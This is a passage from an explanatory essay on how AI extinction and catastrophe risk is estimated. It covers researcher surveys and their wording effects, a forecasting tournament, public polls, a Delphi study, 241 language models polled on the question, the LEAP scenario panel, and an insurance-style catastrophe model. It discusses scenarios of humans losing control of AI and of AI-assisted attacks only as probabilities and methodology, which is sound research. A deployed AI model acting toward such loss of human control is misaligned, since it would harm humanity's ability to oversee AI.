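| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| People's inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI that beats people at every task has extremely bad effects, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

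Extinction from losing control of AI is one form of extinction from AI advances, so it can't be the more probable of the two. Yet the people asked about loss of control gave higher answers. No individual broke the conjunction rule, because each person saw only one of the first three wordings. But the more specific question probably made people think of a cause, much as a detailed story does.

The jump in the median from 5% to 10% reflects a small difference in how the two groups of researchers answered. People tend to answer in round numbers, and the median moves from 5% to 10% once slightly more than half of them give 10% or more. The share who did so was 47% for one wording and 51% for the other, so a difference of four percentage points was enough to double the median.

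The question in the last row went to nearly everyone and had a different format. Respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. They were also told to assume that AI able to beat people at every task would exist, which should raise the probability of disaster if it has any effect. The mean for the extremely bad outcome was still only 9%. Having to leave room for the other four outcomes may have discouraged very high answers, though the two questions also describe the disaster differently.

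Wording had a much larger effect on dates than on the extinction medians. When Grace and her colleagues asked for the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, the typical answer was 17 years away. When they named some years and asked how likely this was to happen by each one, the answers implied 34 years. The combined forecast was 2047 for all *tasks* but 2116 for all *occupations*, even though an occupation consists of tasks.

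AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon". The 5% therefore comes from people who answered less than a year after the release of ChatGPT.

### Whether the worried were more likely to reply

Only 15% of the researchers invited took part. If people who worry about AI were more likely to respond, the figures would be too high. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace gives several reasons to doubt that this explains the 5%. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk. The organisers paid participants, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it, which means few people quit when they reached the questions about extinction.

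Her best evidence is that participants who said they had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%. They are unlikely to have taken part because of a long-standing fear of AI. This is a better defense of the median than of the mean, because a few very worried participants can raise the mean considerably.

A self-selected group can give a very different number. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% from an audience at Harvard University that answered an adapted version of Grace's question before an event about AI risk. The attendees were presumably more interested in the subject than most people, and the organisers had also changed the wording, offered ranges to choose from and asked more than two years after Grace did.

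Grace is more concerned about what respondents had in mind. Some of their written comments mentioned disasters other than extinction, and she thinks literal extinction may account for only a small share of the 5%. Reporting the figure as "a 5% chance that AI kills everyone" would then be wrong even if every respondent had answered carefully. She regards the numbers as rough estimates, useful mainly because they disprove the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried, and because policy already relies on guesses about the future. Other writers dispute that such guesses should guide policy at all.

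### A tournament about the year 2100

The survey took each researcher about 15 minutes, while the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants argue for months, from June to October 2022. Roughly half were superforecasters, and the others were experts on AI, on nuclear or biological risks, or on threats to humanity in general.

Forecasting tournaments normally reward people whose predictions come true. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) point out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that this works poorly for existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and nearer events that can stand in for the distant outcome are hard to find. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the organisers therefore tried bonuses for writing persuasive arguments and for correctly predicting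 other participants' forecasts.

*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes the tournament's four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. They next moved to mixed teams and finally read another team's arguments, which gave experts and superforecasters plenty of chances to learn what the other group knew.

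| Group | Median probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 95% interval for the median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1% to 4% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.5% to 10% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14% |

The intervals show how far a group's median might have moved if the organisers had recruited different people of the same kind, not how unsure the participants were about AI. If a hundred people all answered 1% but had almost no confidence in that answer, the interval would still be very narrow.

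The AI experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters'. For extinction from any cause, the experts' median was 6% and the superforecasters' was 1%. These figures aren't directly comparable to Grace's 5%, because the tournament asked only about extinction by 2100, while her main question included disempowerment and had no end date.

### Four months without agreement

Few participants changed their minds, and the two sides ended almost as far apart as they had begun. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write that this is easier to explain if people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and do so more freely when no result can embarrass them for decades, than if they are Bayesians weighing evidence about the distant future. As evidence, they report that the participants most worried about AI made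 extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated other people's long-run forecasts.

Some participants criticized the tournament itself in comments on the announcement. One said that replies often took more than a week, by which time the details had faded from memory, and that most teammates were known only by anonymous usernames. Another doubted that written comment threads were suited to such complicated subjects. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The format, as well as the participants, may therefore help explain the failure to agree.

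Recruitment also affected the gap. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and effective altruists had been discussing AI risk for years. The experts who stayed were not a random sample of people who know about AI, and the organisers didn't claim they were.

Participants who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. Each person's general sense of how fragile the world is probably influenced all three estimates. That would help explain why arguments about AI persuaded so few people, since they rarely address a belief that general.

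Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of the risk from every source. The organisers hoped that this skill might be an early sign of good long-range judgment. But the task is easier for people with common opinions, who can score well by assuming that others agree with them. The result may therefore partly reflect which views were common in the tournament.

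The Forecasting Research Institute later ran a project with 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The first figure is more than 160 times the second, so an average across all 22 would depend mostly on how many people from each group the organisers had invited.

### What the first 38 answers showed

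By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that participants badly underestimated AI. The table gives the average probability each side had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Top score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
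| Top score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Top score on QuALITY, a reading test with long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Events given a 2.3% probability should happen occasionally, so one such surprise proves little. All four results came out faster than expected, but they aren't four separate failures because the same improvement in language models caused them all.

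The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups performed about equally well across the 38 questions. In climate technology, for example, the experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters expected $4.50, which was closer to the actual price of $7.50. The experts predicted more change than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen.

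Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. Many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which these rules predict well. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. But a median can't correct an error that nearly everyone makes, such as underestimating how fast AI will improve, because it only cancels errors that point in different directions.

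The institute then compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of long-range risk and found correlations close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants did not give consistently higher or lower risk estimates than the least accurate quarter.

For anyone trying to choose between 0.38% and 3%, this is the tournament's most important result. The low estimate carries special weight because superforecasters have been right before. A link between accuracy and low estimates would have been a reason to move towards 0.38%, and a link with high estimates a reason to move towards 3% or beyond. The tournament found neither link, so the track records collected so far can't settle the dispute. This makes Carlsmith's doubts about deferring to superforecasters look more reasonable, but his critics can raise the same doubts about deferring to AI experts, even though the experts were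 better at predicting test scores.

The near-zero correlation doesn't prove that forecasting skill is useless for the long run, because 38 questions give only a noisy measure of skill and few of them were about AI. Participants who were very worried about AI and those who were least worried had also agreed surprisingly closely on 45 shorter-range indicators. Early results therefore do little to show which side is right about the long run, as with the grades for *AI 2027*. More questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

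### Being wrong about speed

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found that AI test results again exceeded most forecasters' expectations. These forecasters were part of a newer expert panel that also gives probabilities for written scenarios.

In Todd's October 2026 scoring of AI forecasts, superforecasters and the public made the largest errors. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had already reached $100 billion in July. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace of progress. So did Todd, although he had been more bullish than most people. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and it had reached 94% by September.

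Superforecasters' errors about the speed of AI progress don't mean they are just as wrong about extinction, because speed is only one part of that estimate. Suppose someone's 0.38% comes from a 50% chance that dangerously capable AI will exist by 2100 and a 0.76% chance that it then causes extinction. If they became certain that such AI will exist, their total would rise to 0.76%, still about a quarter of the AI experts' figure. The superforecasters who judged Carlsmith's premises also expected such systems to be feasible, and their low total came from the later steps.

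Faster progress might also raise the 0.76% by leaving less time to make AI safe. How much it should rise depends on views about alignment and about how governments would respond, which test scores and revenue figures don't measure.

### Five per cent, or one in 15 million

For comparison, the tournament's organisers also surveyed 912 members of the public, all college graduates. When asked for a percentage, the respondents gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

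In a follow-up, the organisers first showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities. These ranged from a coin landing tails (1 in 2) to a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million), and included dying from lightning (1 in 300,000). Respondents then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median estimate fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and to 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

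The estimate of total extinction risk fell by a factor of 750,000. Answers that far apart don't show that the public believes either number. Most of these people probably had no settled probability in mind and based their answers on cues in the form. For example, a blank followed by a percentage sign suggests whole numbers from 1 to 99, while very small odds seem appropriate after a list that includes lightning and presidents.

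The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which mattered more. Commenters on the announcement suggested separating the two effects by giving the same rare examples as percentages, or by keeping the 1-in-X format but using common events, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five. The lower answer is not necessarily closer to what people believe, because examples of rare events can lower their estimates, just as asking for a percentage can raise them.

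Grace doubts that her researchers had the same problem. She argues that someone who means 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would naturally type 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents gave 10% or 50%, which can hardly be attempts to express a tiny number. Researchers who had thought a lot about advanced AI, and so had more practice with such questions, gave similar or somewhat higher figures. She also knows of only this one study that has found the effect.

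Her arguments make it unlikely that the 1-in-X format would lower the answers of people who work with numbers to one in millions, but they don't rule out a smaller effect that still matters. If the format lowered experts' answers by a factor of ten and didn't change superforecasters' answers, the gap between the two groups in the tournament would disappear. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected the format to affect participants less than the public but had no figures for participants.

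Poll results differ even when respondents give percentages. When the research group Rethink Priorities asked Americans for the probability that AI causes extinction by 2100, the median answer was around 15% and the most common answer was about 1%. The college graduates' median for the same outcome was 2%.

### 272 experts and a lower bar for catastrophe

Other surveys get high numbers by asking about smaller disasters. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The anonymity is meant to stop participants from following the most senior person, and the repeated rounds clear up disagreements caused by misread definitions.

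The experts considered 24 kinds of risk, from false information to weapons, over the five years to late 2030. Assuming organisations and governments add no new safeguards, the experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The highest figure in the study's list of the most severe risks was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities. Assuming practical safeguards, the experts still put five risks above 10% and all 24 above 5%.

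These figures are higher than Grace's median and cover a much shorter period, but in the Delphi study a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. A $100 billion loss is a tenth of the damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise, and in his argument even the larger loss is only a step toward humanity losing power. Someone could therefore accept every number in the study and still put the risk of extinction near zero.

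A reader also can't add up the 24 figures, because the categories overlap. An AI that helps somebody make a biological weapon would fit under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", and competition between companies could contribute to either. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance, at least one catastrophe would be 85% likely. If instead the same few events account for most of the answers, the chance could be close to the largest single figure, 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues also warn that the experts may have pictured different harms when rating the same risk, and that harms at the same level may not be equally severe. A permanent authoritarian regime, for example, might be much worse than a million deaths.

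### 241 language models

In November 2026, Kauk put Grace's main question to 241 language models from 33 developers. Each model gave a probability, a range and a likely cause. Because the same model can give different answers to the same prompt, he ran every query five times and averaged the results. The exercise cost about $35.

The models' median estimate was 10%, and the middle 90% of their estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The researchers' answers had varied five times as much. In 88% of the models' answers, the most likely cause of disaster was loss of control over AI.

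The models' agreement is less impressive than it would be among 241 people who had studied the question separately. Developers train the models on much of the same text, including published surveys and famous estimates such as Ord's 10%, and then adjust their behaviour with similar methods. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments and plausibly reflect an average of what people have written.

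A standard formula shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of a large group. If the errors of any two answers have a correlation of ρ, then n answers are worth about as much as this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between them is 0.1, 241 answers count as only about 10 independent answers, and if it is 0.5, they count as about 2. Nobody can measure this correlation for a question without a known answer, but the models' common training makes a high one likely. Newer models also agreed more closely than older ones, which could mean that they are better informed or just that their training has become more alike.

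More expensive models gave higher risk estimates. A typical model's estimate rose from 7% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. Price is a rough guide to capability, so Kauk considers whether more capable systems base their answers partly on some knowledge of what they can do. His data can't distinguish this from differences in training. He suggests training models without the published estimates to see whether their answers change. Until someone does that, several chatbots that all answer "about 10%" are best treated as mostly repeating the same human writing.

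## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel: probabilities conditional on written scenarios

Two people who both put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 5% may be picturing different futures. One may expect AI to remain an assistant and worry about misuse, while the other expects it to outperform everyone within five years but thinks people will probably cope. The Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the 2022 tournament, tries to separate such beliefs in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It gives panelists a written scenario and asks how likely a catastrophe would be in that future.

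### The panel and its three futures

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from universities, AI companies and policy organisations. The panel began in June 2025 and is due to last three years, with a new survey roughly every month. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and explained their answers in writing.

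Many of the questions refer to three descriptions of what AI can do by the end of 2030. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, used the same three in a separate survey of economists and AI experts.

| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance programming | AI can do half the jobs that take an experienced person a day | AI can do almost all the jobs that take five days | AI surpasses every freelance software engineer |
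| Research | AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student | Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells | AI does years of research in months or even days |
| Robots | Robots can unload dishwashers in some homes | Robots do the dishes as fast as people | Robots can help in any home or factory in the world |

In the rapid scenario, AI can also write a book of Pulitzer Prize quality and negotiate the contract for it. All three scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as humans, not how widely people use it.

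LEAP's scenarios each describe the world at one point in time, without the events that lead to it. *AI 2027* specifies which company is ahead and how its government reacts, but LEAP's rapid scenario could have one leading company or twenty, and supervision could be strict or absent. Panelists have to fill in these details themselves before they can judge the risk.

### Catastrophe in a slow world and a rapid one

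Wave 9 of the panel's survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. It asked for the probability of a catastrophe in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population (now more than 800 million people) within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for the slow and rapid futures.

| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid | Ratio | Difference in percentage points |
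|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 | 0.92 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 | 4 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 | 8 |

The institute summarised these results as a "roughly 5x" increase in risk. That fits 2050 and 2100, but the ratio for 2030 is two and a half times that. The 2030 ratio is also the least reliable, because it depends on a probability of 1 in 1,250, and people's estimates of such small probabilities can vary greatly with the format of the question.

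In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk by giving governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to force governments to act first.

The panel thinks those smaller disasters are likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both groups gave an even chance that such an event, if it happens, will happen by 2035. Someone who holds both of the experts' median views would put the chance of such an event by 2035 at 62% × 50%, or 31%.

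Wave 9 also asked about catastrophes of the larger size from any cause. Given rapid progress, the median expert put the chance by 2100 at 15%, compared with 10% for AI alone. The institute calculated the ratio of AI risk to total risk for each person, and the median among experts was about two-thirds in the rapid future and about 30% in the slow one. People with high ratios argued that AI is becoming part of every route to catastrophe, so a catastrophe without AI is hard to imagine. Someone who counts a pandemic as an AI catastrophe because its makers used a chatbot will report a higher AI risk than someone who doesn't, even if they agree about the risk of a pandemic.

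The next survey covered the benefits of AI under the same scenarios. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects American life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 years if progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. In the median forecasts for 2050, annual deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria fall to 500,000 in the rapid scenario and 1.65 million in the slow one. These forecasts are consistent with the 10% risk of catastrophe, because the median can stay at 95 years even if one future in ten is terrible.

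### Combining the scenarios

To get an overall risk from conditional probabilities, we also need to know how likely each condition is. As in Herrington's map, we multiply the risk in each future by that future's probability and add the results. Suppose someone accepts the panel's figures for 2100 and gives the slow future a 70% chance and the rapid one 30%. The slow future contributes 0.7 × 2% = 1.4%, and the rapid one contributes 0.3 × 10% = 3%, so the overall risk is 4.4%. Most of that risk comes from the rapid future, even though it is less likely.

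The real panel has a third, moderate future. In a February 2026 survey that Karger and colleagues describe, the median LEAP expert gave 23.7% to slow progress, 50.2% to moderate and 20% to rapid. Medians needn't add up to 100%, but scaling these so that they do gives about 25%, 54% and 21%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) also reports the experts' 2% risk estimate for 2050 with no scenario attached. Slow progress, with a 1% risk, contributes 0.25 × 1%, or 0.25 points, to that 2%. Rapid progress, with a 5% risk, contributes 0.21 × 5%, or 1.05 points. The remaining 0.7 points must come from the moderate future, which implies a risk there of about 1.3%.

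This is a rough check because it mixes medians from two surveys held three months apart. But 1.3% falls between the answers for slow progress (1%) and rapid progress (5%), and much closer to the slow one, so the figures are at least compatible. On these numbers, the rapid scenario has about a fifth of the probability and contributes about half of the risk.

As with Bates's survey, combining each person's own answers before averaging would be more accurate. If the panelists who most expect rapid progress also think it the most dangerous, multiplying the group's averages gives a total that is too low.

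Readers who disagree with the panel about the pace of AI can keep its risk estimate for each scenario and change the scenarios' weights, which they couldn't do with a single figure for P(doom). There is some reason to give faster progress more weight. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI to score 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after that survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, although one reader pointed out that this meant solving only five of 15 problems. Someone who gives rapid progress 70% and slow progress 30% gets an overall risk of 7.6% by 2100 from the same conditional figures.

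Written scenarios also help show where forecasters disagree. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters of economic growth. One gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% otherwise, which averages 4.4%. The other gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% or 2.4%, which averages about 2.8%. If the second forecaster accepted the first one's 40%, the second's average would rise to 3.8%, so most of their disagreement is about whether rapid progress will happen.

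In the experts' actual forecasts of American growth around 2050, only about 5% of the total spread came from the difference between the rapid-progress scenario and the other two. The rest came from uncertainty and disagreement about what the economy would do within a given scenario. Learning how capable AI will be in 2030 would therefore resolve little of their disagreement about growth.

### Why the gap is not an effect

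The panel's answers describe what experts would expect if they learned that progress had been slow, which is different from what would happen if somebody slowed it. So the 2% and the 10% don't show that slowing AI down would cut the risk by four-fifths.

As an example of a conditional question, Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, asks how a Democratic victory at the next election would change the odds of a stock market crash. This question is about the effect of the victory, unlike "How likely is a crash if the Democrats win?" A weakening economy might both help the Democrats win and cause a crash, so a forecaster could think a crash more likely if the Democrats win without thinking that their victory would cause it.

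The same could be true of AI. Suppose governments are equally likely to be strict or lax about dangerous technology, and the risk of catastrophe is 11% under lax governments and 1% under strict ones, however fast AI develops. Suppose also that progress is rapid 90% of the time under lax governments and 10% of the time under strict ones. The risk given rapid progress is then 0.9 × 11% + 0.1 × 1%, which is 10%. Given slow progress, it is 0.1 × 11% + 0.9 × 1%, which is 2%. These match the panel's figures for 2100, even though slowing AI would not reduce the risk in this example.

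Panelists said rapid progress is itself dangerous because it leaves too little time to adapt, so speed probably causes part of the gap. The survey can't show how much. The institute says only that its scenarios allow it to "partially identify" the additional risk from rapid progress.

The economists in Karger and colleagues' study expect 55% of American adults to be in the labour force in 2050 if AI progress is rapid and 59.2% if it is slow. The paper's abstract uses this gap to attribute about 10 million lost jobs to AI. A footnote adds that worlds with rapid progress probably differ in other ways too, so the gap is not a cleanly identified causal effect. A study could get closer to the causal effect by describing two futures with the same governments, companies and laws, and changing only the speed of AI progress.

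### A share of the vote and a chance of winning

When Murphy and colleagues first released their report in November 2025, they wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress. But the survey had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each description, at the end of 2030, as the best match for the state of AI, rather than how likely each scenario was.

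The difference is like the one between a candidate's share of the vote and their chance of winning. A forecaster who expects a candidate to get 53% of the vote in a two-way race may be 90% sure of victory, and one who expects 23% will be almost certain of defeat. One panelist might answer 23% because they think experts always disagree and about a quarter will call any future rapid. Another might think there is a 23% chance of changes so dramatic that everybody chooses "rapid", and a 77% chance that nobody does. They give the same answer, but the first may think truly rapid progress is impossible.

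A reader of the report noticed the problem, and titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* shows how much the possible answers differ. Someone might believe there is a 23% chance of rapid progress, which is the figure readers want to know, and expect about 86% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and about 20% if it doesn't. Because the institute scores forecasts by their squared error, this person's best answer is the average of those two shares weighted by their probabilities, which is 35%. If it scored them by absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the more likely of the two shares.

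Few people would do this calculation in the middle of a long survey. The question and its descriptions ran to three and a half pages and didn't end with a reminder of what to predict. One superforecaster said afterwards that he had misread it. If many others also gave their own probability of rapid progress, the original 23% may have been close to the truth by accident. The later median of 20% is compatible with that, but nobody can now determine what each respondent meant.

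Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, defended asking about the panel's future verdict. He argued that people in 2030 may disagree about which future arrived, but a vote gives the institute a result it can use to score forecasts. He also argued that this wording limits the influence of a stubborn panelist who will call any future rapid, because that person has to predict what the others will choose. titotal agreed that some questions should be scoreable, but objected that the answer to a single question would mix someone's view of AI with their view of the panel. titotal proposed asking directly for the probability of each future, and then asking separately how the panel would vote.

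In the institute's revised report, the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". Karger maintained that the error did not greatly affect the report's five main findings, each of which had other supporting evidence. titotal agreed that the rest of the report could stand. But this was one of the few questions about AI progress as a whole, and the institute had cited the result twice in its announcement, so people were likely to repeat it.

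A question in the eighth survey, in spring 2026, avoided the problem by asking for the probability that more than half the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. If it does happen, the median expert gives a 50% chance that it happens by 2050. Quoting 2050 alone leaves out that condition. Multiplying the two answers gives only a 40% chance by 2050, and the overall chance doesn't pass 50% until some time between 2050 and 2065.

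### Futures that match none of the three

The reader who noticed the vote-share error also complained that even the slow scenario assumes too much progress, and correcting the report did not resolve this. In that scenario, robots in some homes can make coffee and unload a dishwasher. The reader put the chance of AI reaching the abilities it describes by the end of 2030 below 1 in 1,000. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for a reliable general household robot was mid-2032. Calling this much progress "slow", and offering no slower scenario, could lead panelists to treat it as the least that will happen.

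One of the report's authors replied that some people held the opposite view, that the slow future had already arrived. Both reactions are understandable, because each description combines abilities that may develop at very different speeds. AI that programs better than any freelancer but can't load a dishwasher would fit the rapid column in one row of the table and fall short of even the slow column in another. People taking the survey were instructed to choose the best overall match in such mixed cases, but they had to decide for themselves how to weigh robotics against programming.

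Read literally, each description is a long conjunction that is almost certain to be wrong somewhere, so the three probabilities could never add up to 100%. Choosing the best match solves this because the three descriptions then cover every possible future, but it also makes each label very broad. "Slow" includes a world where AI stops improving tomorrow, and "rapid" includes one where superintelligence arrives in 2028. If panelists read the labels this way in Wave 9, their 10% is an average over futures ranging from very good office software and robots to machines far beyond human control, and the risk in the most extreme of those futures could be several times higher.

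The descriptions also leave out much of what matters for catastrophe. People could die because an AI can design a virus or break into a power grid, or because a government ignores a warning, but not because an AI can write a prize-worthy novel. Two panelists can accept the whole rapid description and still disagree about the danger because they imagine different laboratories, rivals and safeguards. A longer scenario could specify these things, but it would apply to fewer possible futures, and the panel would need many more scenarios to cover the rest.

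## Separate teams for the story and the number: the insurance model

LEAP's panelists read short descriptions of the future and had to imagine the details that would make it safe or dangerous. By contrast, the US Treasury writes a detailed account of a hypothetical terrorist attack every year, and insurers estimate what they would have to pay. In *Dark Speculation* (2025), Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues propose a similar exercise for AI. One group would write stories of AI catastrophes. A separate group of underwriters, the people who assess risks for insurers, would estimate the frequency and cost of such events. Decision-makers would then combine the results.

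### A car bomb in Atlanta

Congress created the terrorism insurance programme in 2002, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Under it, insurers must offer terrorism cover to businesses, and the government pays most of the losses above a certain level. In the 2024 exercise, a car bomb explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. It scatters radioactive caesium, which the wind carries about 10 kilometres to the north-east. Insurers had to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injuries to workers.

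The totals below come from the 2024 and 2026 editions of the U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program*.

| Exercise | Hypothetical attack | Estimated insured loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Attack in Las Vegas | $4.3 billion |
| 2024 | Radioactive car bomb in Atlanta | $10.1 billion |
| 2025 | Attack in Newark | $1.5 billion |
| 2026 | Attack on data centres in Virginia and the cloud services they support | $14.6 billion |

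Insurers can answer because the story is specific enough for them to look up which of their policies cover buildings and workers in the affected area, and what those policies would pay. The totals leave out uninsured damage, liability claims and the policies of small insurers.

The Treasury doesn't ask how likely the attack is, so the loss estimate for Atlanta would be $10.1 billion whether insurers expected such a bomb once in 20 years or once in 20,000. Carpenter and colleagues want underwriters to estimate the frequency as well, which is harder than estimating the loss.

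### Random losses at random times

Their starting point is a standard insurance formula. The total loss over t years is the sum of the losses from however many catastrophes happen in that time:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

N(t) is the number of catastrophes and each Z is the loss from one of them. Both are random. In the simplest version, catastrophes arrive independently at a constant average rate of λ per year, and their sizes don't depend on when they arrive. If the mean loss per event is ξ and the standard deviation of those losses is σ, then:

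expected total loss = λ × t × ξ

variance of the total loss = λ × t × (σ² + ξ²)

chance of at least one event = 1 − e^(−λt)

Suppose a type of attack happens 0.02 times a year on average, or once every 50 years, and costs $5 billion on average. The expected loss is 0.02 × $5 billion, or $100 million a year. The chance of at least one attack in ten years is 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18%. An insurer that saved $100 million every year would have $1 billion after a decade. It would have an 82% chance of needing none of that money, but one average attack would cost five times as much.

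A catastrophe that costs $1 trillion and happens once every 10,000 years also has an expected loss of $100 million a year. But the chance that it happens in a given decade is 0.1%, and no ordinary insurer could pay for it. If every event costs exactly the mean, the standard deviation of one year's loss is about $0.7 billion for the $5 billion attack and $10 billion for the $1 trillion catastrophe. Decision-makers therefore need the frequency and the loss as well as their product.

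The constant rate is a simplification. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that attacks may cluster after someone finds a new weakness, and that damage to a power grid can spread to financial markets. Clustering makes years with several catastrophes more common, even if the long-run average stays the same. The full model also has a term for slow, continuous change, but this was deliberately left out of the exercise, so the estimate would not include harm from AI that builds up gradually, without a distinct disaster.

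### From unimagined to imagined

Carpenter and colleagues sort catastrophes into those that people have observed, those that people have imagined but not yet seen, and those that "God alone knows". Writing a story about an event moves it from the third group to the second. They want to counter what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that the worst thing in the historical record is the worst that can happen.

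A useful story specifies who does what, in what order and in what setting. In the main AI example, a terrorist uses AI to help make a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway, where 5,000 people ride in the contaminated cars. Underwriters would have to estimate the deaths and costs. The story should also contain at least one point where a different decision would have prevented the disaster. Here, the AI's developer could have detected the terrorist's requests and alerted the security services. Such a story can suggest a precaution even if nobody trusts the numbers attached to it.

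The paper's estimator, the process-knowable risk estimate, adds up the expected losses from observed and imagined catastrophes:

estimate = sum of (λ × ξ) for observed risks + sum of (λ × ξ) for imagined risks

The exercise's estimate leaves out risks that nobody imagined. An analyst who takes no part in the exercise may still happen to notice an imagined risk, with probability π. On average, that analyst's estimate is lower than the exercise's by (1 − π) × λ × ξ for each imagined risk, where λ × ξ is the risk's expected annual loss. If the attack with an expected loss of $100 million a year has never been seen, and π is 25%, the shortfall is $75 million a year.

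This shortfall equals the analyst's error only if the underwriters' estimate is right. Suppose the true rate of the attack is 0.002 a year instead of 0.02, so that the true expected loss is $10 million. The underwriters' $100 million is then $90 million too high, while the analyst's $25 million is only $15 million too high. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the underwriters' loss estimates, but they assume that these errors average out to zero, and they concede that an imagined catastrophe offers "no reality check". Their proof therefore shows that imagining more events improves an estimate if underwriters can price those events without bias, but it can't show that they can.

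### Why the writers shouldn't set the odds

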